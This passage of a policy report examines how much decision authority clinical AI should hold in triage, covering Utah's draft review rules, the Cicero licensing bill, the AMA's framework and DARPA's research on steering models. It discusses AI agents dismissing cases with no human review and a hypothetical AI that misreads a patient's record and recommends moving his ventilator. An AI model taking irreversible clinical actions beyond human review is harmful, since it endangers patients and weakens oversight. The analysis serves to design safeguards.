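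In *Randomized Study of the Impact of AI on Perceived Legal Liability for Radiologists*, Bernstein and colleagues (2025) asked mock jurors about a radiologist who missed an abnormality on a scan. The jurors were more likely to side with the patient if an AI system had flagged the abnormality than if the radiologist had worked without AI. They were more lenient toward the radiologist when told how often the system was wrong.

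That last finding matters for sepsis alerts. A jury may think a nurse careless if it hears only that she dismissed a correct warning, but may see her differently if it learns that nearly nine in ten such alerts were false, as with the first Epic model at Michigan. Her lawyer would need the hospital's figures to make this argument, and would still have to show that she had a good reason to dismiss that alert.

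In both experiments, people read short summaries and answered alone. Real jurors hear expert witnesses, receive instructions from a judge and argue with one another, and most malpractice claims never reach a jury. The results are therefore better evidence of which way AI advice may sway a jury than of how often doctors will lose.

The standard of care may also change as clinicians use AI more. That standard depends on what reasonably careful professionals do, so if nearly all of them start acting on a particular alert, a nurse who overrides it will need a stronger reason than she does now. California's new law would still protect her ability to decide, but a jury could find that her decision was negligent.

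## How much decision authority to give AI in triage

The laws described so far mostly concern a clinician's freedom to disagree with software. A hospital also has to decide how much the software may do before anyone can disagree. A triage officer has far more power when the system makes recommendations the officer can ignore than when it acts overnight and the officer finds out in the morning.

### Five levels of authority

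The simplest way to compare systems is to ask what happens if staff do nothing.

| Level | What the AI does | If staff do nothing |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Informs: shows a score or probability | Nothing happens |
| 2 | Recommends an action | Nothing happens |
| 3 | Sets a default that stands unless someone objects | The action goes ahead |
| 4 | Acts, and a person reviews each case afterwards | The action has already happened |
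| 5 | Acts without case-by-case review | The action has already happened, and only a wider audit might reveal a mistake |

The level depends on the rules for using the software. A ventilator score is at level 1 in ASPR TRACIE's template, where staff may use SOFA only to track how ill a patient is. Under the University of California's rules it is close to level 3, because triage officers apply it uniformly and an appeal can correct only the calculation. Melissa Beebe understood the sepsis protocol at UC Davis to require her to draw blood unless a doctor agreed otherwise, which puts it at level 3. The hospital's description puts it at level 2.

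Sentinel, the remote-monitoring agent, is harder to assign to a level because its authority depends on how it rates a reading. Kim and colleagues designed it to sort readings by how soon someone should respond: within 60 minutes for an emergency, within 24 hours if urgent, within 14 days if the reading only needs monitoring, and not at all if it is not an issue. An emergency rating brings in a person, who can disagree with it. After a rating of "not an issue", nobody has to look at the reading, so Sentinel is acting at level 5 unless someone checks those readings too. In the study, which used past readings and affected no patient's care, Sentinel put 323 of 467 readings in the two least urgent categories, so staff relying on it would not have had to look at those within a day. A hospital that wants a person to review its triage agent's decisions therefore has to include the cases the agent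 dismisses.

*From Decision Support to Delegated Clinical Action* (Liu and Liu, 2026) proposes a similar scale and assigns a level to each combination of task and action rather than to a whole product. For Liu and Liu, delegation begins when software may act without a person authorising each case at the time. By this test, level 3 is already delegation, even though a clinician can object.

### Utah's test for meaningful review

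Utah may write a similar line into law. On November 24, 2026, the state's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy posted draft language for the 2027 legislative session, which it calls "not set in stone". Nonalgorithmic's *Utah tested autonomous AI. Now it writes down the rules of engagement* (2026) describes its three classes of clinical AI:

- An assistive system may draft notes or suggest a diagnosis, but takes no clinical action until a licensed provider decides on it.
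- A directive system follows a pre-approved written protocol and acts before any provider has looked at the case.
- An integrated autonomous system makes diagnoses, treats patients or prescribes drugs with no meaningful review at all.

In a meaningful review, a licensed provider evaluates the specific output for the specific patient before it reaches that patient, and has the authority to change or reject it. The draft lists five things that do not count:

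- checking a sample of outputs;
- looking at an output only once the patient has already received it;
- making sure that the software worked or that someone filled in a form, and nothing more;
- letting the output go ahead unless the clinician stops it;
- giving the reviewer too many outputs, or too little time or information, to judge each one.

The fourth exclusion covers everything at level 3, so a hospital could not claim that doctors had reviewed an AI's ventilator rankings merely because they were free to appeal. The fifth exclusion would be harder to enforce, since enough time for an obvious case may be too little for a doubtful one. Washington's triage teams, working from a short form, spent a median of 102 seconds on each case, and an inspector could reasonably judge that to be enough or too little.

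Directive and integrated autonomous systems could operate only under an agreement with the state. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions* explains that such an agreement changes how a rule applies to one AI product, under supervision and for a limited time. An agreement can reduce penalties, but under the draft it could not waive malpractice liability.

A hospital would have to document each AI tool's version and class, the patients it covers, who may act on its output, when a clinician must review or overrule it, who is told about failures, and who is legally responsible. The hospital could not make using the tool a condition of employment. That would help a nurse who distrusts a sepsis model. But in a ventilator shortage, if one triage officer used the ranking and another refused, patients would be competing for the same machines under two sets of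 rules.

The draft's liability rules might also discourage clinicians from overriding the software, because following it would look safer to a cautious clinician. A clinician who acts on a wrong output would be presumed to have met the standard of care, unless a reasonable provider would have caught the error. According to Nonalgorithmic, a clinician who rejects a correct output is assured only that not using AI is not in itself a breach.

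Utah's own pilots have begun by giving AI little authority. In a programme run with the company Doctronic, AI helps renew existing prescriptions, but a licensed practitioner still authorises every request, according to Tanner (2026), in *States split on regulating AI in medicine*. Even so, the state's medical licensing board recommended suspending the programme in April 2026. In October the state approved three more pilots, which could eventually let AI provide care plans and medication without human review (Vaidya (2026), in *Utah approves slew of health AI pilots for drug management, women’s health*).

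### Licensing a provider or licensing a function

The Cicero Institute, a policy group founded by Palantir co-founder Joe Lonsdale, wants states to go much further. Its model bill, *The AI Clinical Services Act* (2026), would license companies that deliver care through AI as a new kind of health care provider. At the highest of the bill's four levels, the AI could "independently diagnose, treat, triage, or prescribe" without a human supervising each case.

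The institute argues that people will use AI for health care whatever legislators do, and that shortages of doctors are already harming patients. This argument is strong where patients would otherwise go weeks without care, but weaker in a ventilator shortage, because licensing an AI provider doesn't add ventilators.

A company would start with a provisional licence, normally for two years, and would get a full one if its AI performed at least as well as a reasonably prudent human in the same specialty. If the state did not decide within 90 days, or 120 days where research ethics review was needed, the company would automatically get a provisional licence on its sworn statement. Any rule that materially restricted what AI providers could do would need a two-thirds vote of an advisory board and substantial evidence of a risk to patients. Each company would name a physician as medical director,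 but that role alone would not make the physician liable for the AI's outputs.

Disclosure would give patients some protection. Those treated by a supervised system could request human review, possibly at extra cost or with a delay. Before being treated by a fully autonomous system, patients would have to acknowledge that it was autonomous, and they could go to a human provider instead. These rights suit someone renewing a prescription, but an unconscious patient who needs a ventilator cannot acknowledge anything or look for another hospital.

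The act also has a deeper problem with rationing, because it would require supervised and autonomous AI providers to act "solely in the best clinical interest of the patient". A treating doctor has roughly the same duty, but a triage officer has to weigh patients against each other. A system that ranked two people for the last ventilator could not meet this requirement for both.

Earlier versions of the act failed in Idaho and Iowa in 2026. The Iowa bill described software as advisory if the clinician was expected to "review, contextualize, and determine whether and how to act" for each patient encounter. Under the institute's August text, the clinician is only expected to determine how to proceed, which a quick click might satisfy.

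The American Medical Association (AMA), the largest organisation of American doctors, responded in October with its own framework. Nonalgorithmic's *Who answers when the machine holds the license?* (2026) compares the two. The AMA's principle is that "clinical authority should be earned through evidence and maintained through demonstrated performance". The AMA accepts the word "licensure" only for permission to operate in a defined clinical capacity, not to practise medicine. The framework's four questions cover which tasks an AI agent may perform, in which situations, and who is accountable for it (Vaidya, *AMA releases governance framework for agentic AI in healthcare*, 2026). A later brief on liability would hold each party responsible according to its authority, its access to information and its ability to prevent harm.

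This is a shift from June, when the AMA's delegates adopted a policy that AI should be an assistive tool and not an autonomous decision-maker. The October framework sets conditions for AI to take over clinical functions, which assumes that some systems will do more than assist. The association still opposes licensing AI as a physician, as AMA's *Who can be licensed as a physician?* shows. Some clinicians object altogether to expanding AI's role in this way. *Healthcare workers warn*, from the AFT, a union of teachers and health workers, reports fears that the Cicero act would weaken patient protections and erode human relationships in care.

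The AMA's approach suits triage better, because a hospital could let software sort incoming cases without letting it reallocate ventilators. But it leaves open how good the evidence has to be. Brian Anderson, who runs the Coalition for Health AI, asked whether 95%, 80% or 70% accuracy would be enough for a sepsis algorithm, and told Tanner that nobody knows. For reallocation, the hospital needs to know how often the system is right about which of two patients is more likely to survive, particularly when their chances are close, and a single accuracy figure would not show that.

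### Matching an algorithm to a chosen decision-maker

Competent triage officers often disagree, so they don't provide a single standard for judging AI. In 2022 DARPA, the US military's research agency, started the In the Moment programme to study decisions on which competent people disagree, using battlefield and mass-casualty triage as test cases. The programme aims to make an algorithm decide as a particular trusted person would, without assuming that there is one right answer.

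In this method, researchers first give people triage scenarios and infer from their choices how strongly they show attributes such as a willingness to take risks. Developers then steer an algorithm toward a chosen person's profile, and evaluators score how closely its decisions match. The programme also planned to show triage professionals decisions made by people and algorithms, without revealing which were which, and ask whom they would trust to decide for them.

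*Language Models are Alignable Decision-Makers* (Hu, Ray and colleagues, 2024) reports an early test of whether prompts can steer language models' triage decisions. The researchers wrote 62 triage scenarios covering six attributes, including fairness, risk aversion, close adherence to protocol and moral desert, the idea that some patients deserve treatment more than others. For example, a medic who weighs moral desert heavily might treat the victim of an attack before the attacker. The researchers described an attribute in the prompt and told the model to favour or disregard it. Prompting alone could steer the models' choices, and taking a weighted vote over several answers made the choices match the instructions more closely.

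These were small open models, well behind the best systems of 2026, so the result probably understates how precisely developers could now steer an AI. But matching a person's values does not show that the person or the algorithm saves more lives, and the scenarios had no real patients whose survival could be measured.

The method would help make a triage policy explicit. A hospital could see that one officer consistently takes more risks than another and choose between them before a crisis, though it would still need a legitimate way to choose. An algorithm matched to a respected surgeon would also copy the surgeon's prejudices, and civil-rights law limits which values a hospital may adopt, whoever holds them. The ventilator protocols described earlier do not consider moral desert.

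### The case for a binding output

Supporters of a binding output can first argue that it is more consistent, since a SOFA score varies less than the judgements of Washington's triage teams did. A language model is less consistent than a points table. When Kim and colleagues ran Sentinel five times on each of 100 readings, all five answers matched for 83 readings. For the other 17, a patient's priority would have depended partly on chance. That is still good agreement compared with their clinicians, but it weakens the claim that software treats identical cases the same way. Consistency can also spread a mistake, as when a score overestimates the risk of death for Black patients in every hospital that uses it.

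The evidence on speed is also mixed. Sentinel took a median of 94.5 seconds per reading, longer than the clinicians in the same study, but the clinicians were given prepared summaries, while Sentinel had to look up each patient's conditions, medicines and past readings itself. The saving comes mostly from automating that search and from working at all hours. At a median cost of $0.34 a reading, Sentinel could bring close monitoring to programmes that cannot pay for doctors around the clock.

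The need to relieve staff is a better reason to let AI filter cases than to let it decide them. *Situated Action in Pre-Hospital Critical Care Dispatch* (Wilson, Roach and colleagues, 2026) describes a Welsh control room where two people on 12-hour shifts watch a list of nearly 2,000 emergency calls a day and send critical-care teams to about 15. It concludes that the first of three decision steps is the most promising place for unobtrusive help. It also cites an earlier emergency-dispatch project in which a highly accurate algorithm failed to improve people's decisions, so even a modest role for AI needs testing on the job.

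The strongest argument for a binding output is that it leaves less room for favouritism. It stops a persuasive doctor from getting the output overridden, but the doctor can still bias the inputs, for example by describing the patient's illness in more hopeful terms. Software that reads free-text notes might be easier to influence this way than a SOFA score. A hospital that makes an output binding would need to check the inputs more carefully.

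### The case for a human last word

A person at the bedside may have information that the software lacks. Adam Hart saw a dialysis catheter, and Melissa Beebe knew about her patient's leukaemia. Public Citizen's *Letter to Utah Office of AI Policy* (2026) similarly argues that even a routine prescription renewal can depend on whether the patient has new side effects or takes a new drug. This argument is weakening as AI systems read more of the record. In the weight-gain case described earlier, Sentinel used a recent hospital discharge that most of the clinicians apparently gave too little weight. The argument still holds for information that nobody has recorded yet, such as how a patient looks or what his daughter has just said.

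A hospital can use what treating doctors know about their patients without giving every clinician a veto. It could require the software to prompt them for missing facts before it ranks patients, and to use their answers in the ranking. This works only if the doctor can name the relevant fact and the model can use it. The ability to reject the output matters most when the doctor can say only that the patient looks much better than yesterday.

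Accountability is a separate argument. Nonalgorithmic points out that a physician's licence binds a person whom a board can examine, discipline and ask to explain a choice, while the Cicero act would license a company and largely shield its medical director. This is a good reason to make someone answer for an AI's decisions, but that person need not approve each one. Utah's draft would treat whoever controls an autonomous system as a health care provider, and a patient could recover full damages from any one of them. That rule would provide compensation and give controllers a reason to be careful, but it would not give the patient's family someone who had considered the case and could explain the decision.

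Patients may also trust a decision more if a person made it. A hospital should ask its own patients about this, as DARPA's planned test would ask professionals whom they would trust. Patients who have seen favouritism in hospitals might prefer the algorithm, at least for ranking, but still want a human to explain the result.

### Authority in name only

All of these arguments for giving a human the final decision assume that the person can use that authority. Suppose a triage officer must confirm one AI ranking a minute, sees only a name and a colour for each patient, and expects trouble if a patient dies after she rejects the AI's ranking. The hospital can truthfully say that a human approved every decision, but she has almost no chance of finding a mistake.

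Requiring a triage officer's approval can be worse than openly letting the AI decide if she cannot really make the decision herself. A hospital that knows its system acts alone has a reason to test it, limit what it can do and watch the results. If the hospital believes the officer is catching the errors, it may do less of all three, and she may take the blame for a decision that was not really hers. Automation bias makes this worse, because a tired reviewer is likely to accept a plausible recommendation.

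Utah's fifth exclusion deals with time and information. The information may become harder to get after December 28, 2026, when federal rules will stop requiring certified record systems to show how a predictive tool was built and how it performs. The draft would require hospitals to obtain that information themselves. The third requirement is protection from punishment, and California's governor vetoed a bill that would have provided it.

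It also helps if the reviewer forms a view before seeing the AI's recommendation. In a study that Nonalgorithmic describes, about 75% of mock jurors sided against a radiologist who read a scan only after the AI had flagged it, compared with 53% when the radiologist had also read it beforehand. The jurors judged blame, not accuracy. Still, a hospital that wants independent review could have the officer record her own estimate first, at least in a sample of cases, and compare it with the software's. If she accepts every recommendation, including ones the hospital has deliberately made wrong, her review is not working.

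### An AI that recommends moving a ventilator

An invented case shows how far the safeguards on the triage officer's role would work for AI. A 61-year-old man has been on a ventilator for six days. At 2 a.m. an AI system estimates his chance of survival at 40%. A woman who has just arrived has a 60% chance if she gets a ventilator within the hour, but none is free. The hospital allows reallocation when the estimates differ by at least 15 points, so the system recommends giving her his ventilator. But the system has misclassified his old kidney damage as new kidney failure. With the error corrected, his estimated chance would be 52% and he would keep the ventilator.

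The separation between ranking patients and treating them carries over only partly to AI. If the system that ranks patients also advises the man's doctors on his treatment, the hospital has recombined the duties that planners separated, even though the AI seems to have an advantage over a doctor in having no patient of its own to favour. The hospital should use a different system for ranking, and the officer who confirms the move should not be treating either patient. Two systems may still be less independent than two officers. If both run on the same underlying model, they may make the same mistake about his kidneys, and their agreement would then give staff false reassurance.

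An appeal would need wider grounds than it has now. The University of California's committee asks whether the team calculated the score correctly. With a points table, the committee can find the kidney error this way, at least if the rules tell staff to allow for old damage. A learned model usually calculates exactly as its developers intended, so an appeal limited to arithmetic would almost always fail. The man's doctor should be able to argue that an input is wrong, a relevant fact is missing or the man differs from the patients in the training data. The committee should then make the same checks for the woman, who has no one at the hearing to speak for her.

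Review before an irreversible act is the safeguard that carries over best. The AI can keep updating its estimates at level 1 or 2, because doing so hurts no one. Moving the ventilator should wait until an officer has examined both cases and agreed. In the example, this gives the officer a chance to notice that the man's creatinine was just as high last year.

Waiting is harder to justify here than before most irreversible acts, because doing nothing is also irreversible for the woman. If the estimates of 40% and 60% were right, leaving the ventilator where it was in 100 such cases would lead to 20 more deaths on average than moving it. With the corrected estimate the figure is eight, and under the hospital's own rule a gap that small is too uncertain to act on. A hospital therefore needs a deadline, perhaps 20 minutes, and a second officer who takes over if the first does not answer. If neither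 answers, the ventilator should stay with the man. If the AI could proceed without an answer, its recommendation would become a level 3 default, and a hospital could save money by leaving the reviewer's post empty.

Software is in some ways easier to audit than people. The Cicero act would make companies keep a copy of each version of their algorithm for two years, so that inspectors could replay a decision. But it exempts components that the company cannot access, such as another firm's general-purpose language model, which could be the part that made the error about the man's kidneys. A replay might also give a different answer, as Sentinel sometimes did. The hospital should therefore save the inputs and output when the decision is made. As with any triage audit, the man's death after losing his ventilator would not show that the estimate was right.

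An AI differs from a triage officer most clearly in scale. An officer who misreads kidney tests affects the patients on her shifts, while a model with the same fault could affect every hospital that uses it on the same night, though one correction can also fix it everywhere. Liu and Liu propose that hospitals downgrade or suspend an AI's authority when the conditions that justified it no longer hold, and a new disease should count as such a change. Han and Koch could advise against New York's fixed checks once they saw that COVID-19 patients were recovering more slowly than influenza patients. An AI that had learned from influenza cases might have kept recommending that doctors take COVID-19 patients off ventilators until someone removed its authority to rank patients.
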